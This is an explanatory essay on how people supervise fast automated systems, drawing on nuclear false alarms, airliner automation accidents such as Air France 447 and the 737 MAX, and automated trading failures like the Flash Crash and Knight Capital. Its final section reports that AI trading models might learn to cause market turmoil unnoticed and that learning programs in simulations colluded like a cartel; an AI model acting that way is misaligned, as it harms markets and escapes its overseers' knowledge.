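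According to the Kremlin, Russia and the United States agreed in February that they should start arms talks quickly (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same vow about nuclear war in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

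### Two false alarms

Treaties limit what governments may build, but they give little protection against false alarms from warning systems. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters that controlled American bombers and missiles.

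Senior duty officers held an emergency conference. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar stations that would have detected a real attack. None had detected any missiles, and after about six minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false. A test scenario simulating an attack had entered the live warning system.

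The officers stopped this alarm by checking the screens against sensors that did not share the fault. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site. That removed one cause of false warnings, but in June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip produced more.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came at a worse time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring a new satellite warning system from a bunker south of Moscow when the system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more.

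Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although missiles that had just taken off would still have been beyond their range. No missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

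Historians disagree about how close the incident came to war, because Petrov could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. But the warning went no further than his desk because of one officer's judgement, and another officer might have passed it on.

### What 80 quiet years show

If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly chance of 1%, the chance of 80 years without one is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. The absence of a nuclear catastrophe since 1945, which people now find reassuring, is therefore consistent with a yearly risk of 1%.

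| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of catastrophe in the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 4% | 4% | 96% |

Statisticians often reject an assumption if it would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. By that standard, 80 quiet years show only that the yearly risk was probably below about 4%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of quiet years, so showing that the risk was below 1% would take about 300 quiet years.

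Survival is still some evidence of safety. Suppose that in 1945 someone had thought a yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.1% and one of 1% equally likely. After eighty years without nuclear war, they should think the lower figure about twice as likely as the higher one. That is reassuring, but it still leaves about a one-in-three chance that the higher figure is right.

The real risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in 1995. This doesn't change the result much, because the chance of surviving the whole period depends almost entirely on the average yearly risk. But the past average is a poor guide to the future if limits are lapsing and more countries are adding warheads.

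A reasonable objection is that this calculation ignores what happened during those years. Near misses are also occasions on which safeguards worked. In 1979 the officers checked a second source of information, and nobody launched. A near miss that a safeguard stopped does not by itself show that the weapons were out of control.

A caught error is, as the objection holds, better evidence that the safeguards work than a quiet year in which nothing tested them. But the number of known alarms is small. Even if safeguards had stopped all of ten serious alarms, the same 5% standard would still allow a chance of about one in four that the next would get through. How the alarms were stopped also matters, because officers can repeat a check against independent sensors every time, whereas another officer on duty might not have shared Petrov's scepticism.

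### Human control of nuclear launch

Both alarms ended safely because people had a few minutes to doubt the computer warnings. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a binding treaty, had no means of checking compliance, and did not cover Russia or the other nuclear powers. It set a norm that is easy to accept, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a computer.

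AI already contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Outside experts assume that its main uses are maintenance, training and routine monitoring rather than launch authority or targeting, but secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

A rule about who can order a nuclear launch protects people only if that person can question the information behind the order. A president with sole authority to launch might have six minutes to act on a warning that software had produced, filtered and ranked. The president would still make the decision, but might have no practical way to recognize a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1983.

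### The nuclear analogy in AI governance

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this history, including calls for an "IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. The closest parallel is that governments fear a competitor will gain a decisive advantage, which makes restraint harder. In one model from the review, by Stafford and colleagues, safety work can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

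Just as only four countries had nuclear weapons by 1963, only a small number of companies build frontier AI models today. But states controlled early nuclear technology, while private firms lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect AI to be easier for newcomers to develop and deploy.

The analogy is much weaker for inspection. Nuclear inspectors count a scarce material that every bomb needs, whereas AI is software, and people can copy a finished model like any other file. Computer chips may be the closest counterpart to uranium, but they emit no radiation that detectors could find, and controlling them does little once a trained model has leaked.

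A nuclear bomb does not act by itself or adapt to its surroundings. It goes off only if someone launches it or there is an accident. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think accidents are probably easier to manage with nuclear weapons than with AI. They also note that more warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas more capable AI may keep bringing advantages. It is therefore easier for a government to decide that it has enough bombs than that it has enough AI.

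Hatz replies to such criticism that the differences between the cases can make a comparison useful, because they show which policies would fail if governments copied them. She also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a scheme that seems to lock in one country's lead. On their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. These are good reasons to study the nuclear case, but not to expect that AI will turn out as well.

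### The four questions for nuclear weapons

The leaders of nine countries and the officers under them hold most of the power to stop nuclear weapons from being used. In the United States the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Most other governments used the power they had, which was to refuse to build the bomb. People living in target cities have very little say over whether the weapons are used, and the Marshall Islanders had no say over the nuclear tests on their islands.

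Nuclear weapons can do harm within half an hour, but people have taken years to introduce controls on them. Coded locks came 17 years after Hiroshima, the first test ban after 18 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 25. People could not correct the harm from a full-scale nuclear war in time, so their only means of control is to prevent one.

Governments have relied on locks, treaties, inspections and fear of retaliation to prevent the spread and use of nuclear weapons. Together these have kept the number of nuclear states low and allowed large cuts in warheads, though the cuts came only after four decades in which the arsenals mostly grew. Some of these gains have been temporary. American and Soviet leaders first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and American and Russian leaders let the last such limits expire in 2026.

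Several of these remedies could work for AI. Governments can require a human decision before the most dangerous actions, and engineers can build in independent checks and enough time to use them. Inspection is less likely to work, because inspectors need something scarce to count. Fear of retaliation may deter a government from misusing AI, but it doesn't prevent faults like the one that made NORAD's screens show missiles that didn't exist.

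## Automation in the airliner cockpit

Airliners provide much better evidence than nuclear false alarms of how reliably people can supervise a machine. The false alarms are too rare to show this, while trained pilots oversee automatic controls on nearly 40 million flights a year and investigators study the crashes in detail. Flying became far safer over the decades when computers took over most of the work. But pilots were bad at some of the tasks that automation left them, and the industry needed many years and many accidents to learn how to allow for this.

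### What computers took over

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an automatic stabiliser over Paris in 1914 by raising both hands while his mechanic walked along the wing. Early autopilots did little more than keep an aircraft level and on course. Modern ones can climb, turn, descend and, at suitable airports, land in fog. An autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director shows pilots which way to move the controls, so a pilot flying "by hand" may only be following a computer's instructions.

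In the early 1980s flight management computers began to take over navigation as well. Pilots enter the route before departure as a series of points, heights and speeds. The computer calculates times and fuel use, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point in turn. Other computers monitor the aircraft's systems and warn the crew about faults.

Airbus went further with the A320, which entered service in 1988. The pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and normally block any command that would stall the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes a 1986 article promising that the A320 would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

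In a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts suggested how to divide work between people and machines. He judged people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. He judged machines better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, storing information briefly and doing many things at once. Part of his list is out of date, since computers now recognise many patterns better than people do. A more lasting objection is that the list treats people's abilities as fixed, when a person who hands a task to a machine may become worse at it.

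### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but operators are still left with the tasks that designers don't know how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

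By the time an operator takes over from an automatic controller, something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. But physical skills fade without practice, and an operator who has spent months watching the controller may overcorrect like a beginner. He may then be unable to tell whether something is wrong with the process or he misjudged his last action.

Operators who only monitor a process lose their knowledge of it too, because people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once done the job by hand and whose successors would lack that experience. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over within seconds must act on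 very little information.

Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour without losing attention. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to write down readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If managers installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the operator faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" in trying to check those decisions as the computer makes them.

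She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or training them on simulators if that was impractical. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

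### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so his two copilots had to fly by hand at night. Air France had never trained them to fly by hand at high altitude.

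The aircraft had been flying steadily before its airspeed readings went wrong, and they were wrong for about a minute at most. The pilots had a procedure for losing these readings, which was mostly to set a suitable nose angle and engine power, but neither of them called for it. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled within a minute.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The measured speed then fell so low that the computers rejected the data that triggered the alarm, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the data became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

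The crew had to take over at a difficult moment and lacked practice, much as Bainbridge had described. The design of the warning also made their task harder, as did the separate control sticks, which gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that the probes could ice up, and Air France had fitted the first of its aircraft with new probes two days before the crash. Other crews had survived similar failures without following the procedure, so the people responsible concluded that the risk was under control.

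### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing did not tell 737 MAX pilots about a system that could push the aircraft's nose down. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail whenever a sensor showed the nose too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, which made the aircraft easier to sell.

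On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor, and the MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to his copilot, who did not counter it enough. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The evening before, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail, reportedly at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit. The good outcome depended partly on who happened to be there, as it did with Stanislav Petrov in 1983.

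After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor, and airlines kept flying the MAX. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off, but the plane was going too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

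Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS fault within about four seconds. It relied on them to keep the aircraft safe without checking how they would react to several alarms at once. More hand-flying practice might have saved Air France 447, but it would have helped the Lion Air crew much less, because they also needed to know what was moving the tail.

### What pilots forget

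Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well ordinary pilots keep their skills, which accidents alone cannot show. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, they put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots flew some stages with full automation and others with only some of it or none. An experienced copilot sat beside them and carried out tasks on request, but did not offer advice or point out problems.

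The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, even though only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and flight director off. On the arrival stage, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot and 15% without either aid, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

Navigation without the flight management computer was much worse. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Most of the pilots could still operate the old radio navigation equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

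The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults:

| Faulty reading | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 | 11 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet |
| Heading | 15 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 triggered a stall warning |

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447, except that correct speed readings never returned. Most pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but half of them triggered the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they practised recognising strange instrument readings at their airlines did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

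During normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings after the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow closely what the automation is doing. The results fit this explanation, but the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show that automation caused the errors. The sample was also small, with sixteen volunteers, and a real copilot would have caught some of the mistakes.

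### Automation bias

Pilots can also make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in 80 students performing a simulated flying task. They gave half the students a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response, and told that group that the aid was not perfect but the gauges were always right.

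When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it in about 65% of cases. They had the information they needed to catch these errors, so the aid apparently replaced their own checks instead of adding to them.

Professional pilots showed automation bias too. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, nearly all the pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, although no other instrument showed a fire. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. The bias also occurs outside aviation. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers and students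 who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. Researchers are now looking for the same bias, and for loss of skill, in people who use generative AI.

Adding a human check to a machine therefore gives much less protection than two independent checks would. This doesn't make computer aids harmful overall, because the students with the aid did badly on the events it got wrong, and a good aid gets few events wrong.

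### The moral crumple zone

When supervision fails, people often blame the supervisor. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a system he had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

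Elish uses Air France 447 as an example. Official investigators described failures of training, equipment and feedback as well as the crew's mistakes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. US rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight a computer controls. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over, so under those rules a failed handover after that can only be the pilot's failure.

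Her argument does not excuse every operator, and the Air France pilots did make serious errors. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and she does not think operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed a computer fault. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the error to the manufacturer.

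On 21 May 2026, a French appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Air France 447, reversing their 2023 acquittal. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), and gave each the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. The judges called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with icing and poor training (Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*). Airbus announced the same day that it would appeal to France's highest court of ordinary law (Airbus' *AF447 Flight*, 2026). The case shows that companies cannot always leave the blame with the crew, but the families waited 17 years for a ruling that could still be overturned.

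### How flying became safer

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about 39 times lower. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reported one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board, above the five-year averages of six and 198. One crash, Air India 171, accounted for 241 of the deaths, so a single year's figures are weak evidence of a trend. No aircraft crashed in 2025 because its pilots lost control in flight, which is how Air France 447 crashed. The only other year in which IATA recorded no crashes of this kind was 2020.

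Automation deserves some of the credit for the long decline in accidents, along with better engines, weather forecasts and warnings of high ground. The industry also built a system for finding and correcting mistakes. Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to satisfy regulators that a catastrophic failure of any system is extremely improbable, which usually means less than one chance in a billion per flight hour. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed a weakness in this process. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and the safety analysis depended on Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

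Crews also report mistakes that cause no harm. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system to share such warnings. Pilots have a reason to report their errors because NASA removes the names from the reports and the FAA generally does not penalise unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

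Simulators let crews practise failures that are too dangerous to rehearse in the air. The accidents of 2009, including a stall near Buffalo that killed 50 people, led regulators to demand more of this training. The FAA adopted rules in 2013 that required airline pilots to practise full stalls, manual flying and unreliable airspeed in simulators, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. It also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. These are largely the remedies Bainbridge had proposed thirty years earlier.

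Governments still fail to report properly on many accidents, which keeps other airlines from learning from them. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 as their international obligations required, and only 19% in Africa.

### Control of the cockpit, and of AI

Pilots can disconnect an autopilot at once, but they can stop a hidden system like MCAS only if they recognise the problem and know which switch to use. Manufacturers can change the design, and regulators can ground a whole fleet. Passengers can refuse to fly, though few know enough about an aircraft's software to decide when they should.

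In all three accidents the pilots had between four and twelve minutes to respond, while the institutions responsible for correcting the faults took months or years. The MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first crash. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots must now train for it. After Air France 447, the new simulator training took ten years to become compulsory in the United States.

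Aviation nevertheless comes closer to a balance of control than factories or nuclear weapons did, because each crash harms a limited number of people and the lessons can protect everyone who flies afterwards. AI developers could copy much of this by reporting incidents without blaming the user, testing how people respond to a system's errors, and telling users everything the system can do. They also have one advantage over aircraft makers, since they can correct a model that runs on their own computers for all its users at once.

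But aviation's methods work best when many similar flights use designs that change slowly. Showing that a new airliner is at least as safe as today's average would take about 17 million flights without a fatal accident, by the rule used above for quiet years. The world's airlines make that many flights in just over five months, but a single new model needs many years. The MAX had made only about half a million flights when it crashed for the second time, and the good record of earlier 737s had not shown the danger of MCAS. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, and people use each model for tasks that vary far more than flights do. A long record with one model is therefore weaker evidence about the next, and people may have little time to learn how a model fails before developers replace it.

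## Automated share trading

People who supervise trading programs can have far less time to act than the pilots of Air France 447, who had more than four minutes to save their aircraft. A program can send thousands of orders in a second and lose millions of dollars before anyone has found the fault. Wiener's warning that criticism of a fast machine may come too late applies here. Markets have dealt with the problem by setting limits in advance on how far prices may move, or how much a firm may trade, before the computers have to stop.

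### Why speed pays

An exchange lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell each share. Some trading programs only carry out a person's decision, for instance by splitting a pension fund's large sale into small orders so that it doesn't push the price down. High-frequency traders use programs that also choose what to buy and sell, and may hold a share for only a few seconds. Many of these traders offer to buy at, say, $10.00 and sell at $10.01, and earn the difference.

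Speed is profitable because prices quickly go out of date. If a futures contract on American shares rises in Chicago, the shares are briefly too cheap in New York, and the first program to buy them makes the profit. Anyone offering those shares must be just as fast to withdraw the offer. Firms therefore rent space beside the exchanges' computers and pay for cables that save a few thousandths of a second. By 2019, computer programs accounted for 92% of US share trading volume, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025).

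### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the most famous failure of automated trading and described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors began the day worried about Greek debt, and by 2:30 in the afternoon the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 2.5%. Traders had also become less willing to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Standing offers to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

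At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had previously taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand.

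High-frequency traders probably bought the first contracts, but they rarely hold many for long, and at 2:41 they began selling too. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them back and forth, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

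At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. IFM, an American institute for financial education, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said that its safeguards had worked as designed. It also pointed out that share prices kept falling after the futures had stopped, because the stock market had no such pause. The company had an interest in praising its safeguard, and one episode can't show that buyers would have stayed away without it. But the timing is consistent with the pause having helped, and the regulators' staff also concluded that it had.

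Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop after a large price move so that staff could check for errors. This was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had no serious buyers left. Market makers had to quote a price at all times, so they had left placeholder offers as low as a penny and as high as $100,000, and ordinary investors' orders went through at those prices.

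At its lowest, the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Most shares were back to reasonable prices by 3:00. After the market closed, exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 level, so investors who had sold at half price got nothing back.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff blamed the large sale and other programs' reactions to it in a nervous market. CME Group replied that the sale was a genuine hedge and only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. The percentage is a weak defence, because much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts around. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the fund sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors selling to change their longer-term holdings, including the fund, sold just over 80,000 net, while those buying for the same reason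 bought only about 50,000.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises several findings by other researchers, who emphasised different causes. The data firm Nanex pointed to an overload of price quotes and delays in the New York exchange's data, along with the sale and the news from Greece. A study of the futures market's records concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

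In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash he had placed about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all the orders in the period, according to Fortune (2016). He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government find other cheats (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)). But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin analysed detailed trading data in *The Flash Crash* (2016) and thought it "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash, according to *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. They agreed with the regulators' first explanation.

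The finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that prices in different markets had drifted apart just before the crash, and that traders who normally buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one had stopped. By their account, the fund was a victim and lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling into a market cut off from other buyers. Yueshen adds in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the true cause is still not understood.

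Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, because the parts of both affect each other in complicated ways and with little slack. If that is right, there may be no single cause to find. The five-second pause didn't depend on finding one, and the SEC likewise began designing limits on price moves in May 2010, while its staff were still investigating.

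### Knight Capital

A fault in one firm's software can be just as hard to stop. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally used a count of completed trades to determine when to stop, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test the function afterward. The new code also reused the signal that had switched the old function on.

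When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop it. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

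Knight had no rule about when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept sending orders. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers repeat the same error. Like the pilots of the 737 MAX, they had a switch but made little use of it because they didn't know what was wrong. Unlike the pilots, they didn't need to know, because cutting the connection would have stopped the orders whatever the fault was.

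### Limits set in advance

Nobody can judge 1,500 trades a second, so exchanges and regulators stopped relying on people to do it. People now set limits while markets are calm, and computers enforce them. This is nearly the reverse of the cockpit, where a person has to take over when the computer fails.

In June 2010, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began replacing these halts with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price. For most large companies the band is 5% either side of that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every US exchange. A separate rule, introduced after the 1987 crash, halts the whole stock market. Since 2013 it has applied when the S&P 500 falls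 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. Regulators also banned the placeholder quotes at absurd prices.

Other limits apply before an order reaches the exchange. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to block orders that look wrong or exceed a set amount of credit or capital. Their chief executives must certify the controls each year. Knight broke this rule. It had reviewed its controls without considering what would happen if the software that sent the orders failed. The European Union has gone further since 2018 by requiring firms that use trading programs to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

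### How the limits have worked

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the Dow dropped almost 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. The price bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Some of the halts made matters worse for exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, because traders could not tell what a fund was worth while many of its shares were not trading. They held back, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a halt.

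Trading halts with badly chosen limits can cause the panic they are supposed to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. Because the two limits were close together, investors had reason to sell before the second one stopped trading. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then dropped the scheme.

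The pandemic triggered the American market-wide trading halt on four days in March 2020, its hardest test so far. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but prices kept falling until 23 March. A pause gives people time to find out whether prices are falling for a good reason, and in this case the pandemic was a good reason.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it but only warned the trader about the rest. The trader could dismiss the pop-up, which contained 711 warnings, without reading them all, and a program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

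Price bands also miss small, very fast jumps. Henrichs and colleagues counted cases in which a share moved more than 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds, over more than ten trades. They found 526 in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a slightly different 100 in 2021. A third of the 2021 cases happened on one day, 28 January, nearly all in American Airlines during a buying frenzy, so the figures are poor evidence of a steady increase. The researchers think most of these jumps happen when there are briefly too few offers, and that either people or programs can trigger them. Nobody can step in within 1.5 seconds, so markets allow these jumps and limit only larger ones.

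### AI in trading

Most share-trading programs followed rules that people had written. Newer ones may learn their own strategies, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, without its managers intending or knowing it.

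In simulations published in 2025, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found some support for the worry about unintended strategies. Programs that learned by trial and error came to hold back from competing, much like a cartel, though they could not communicate. The programs were simple and the market artificial, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible, not that it is happening.

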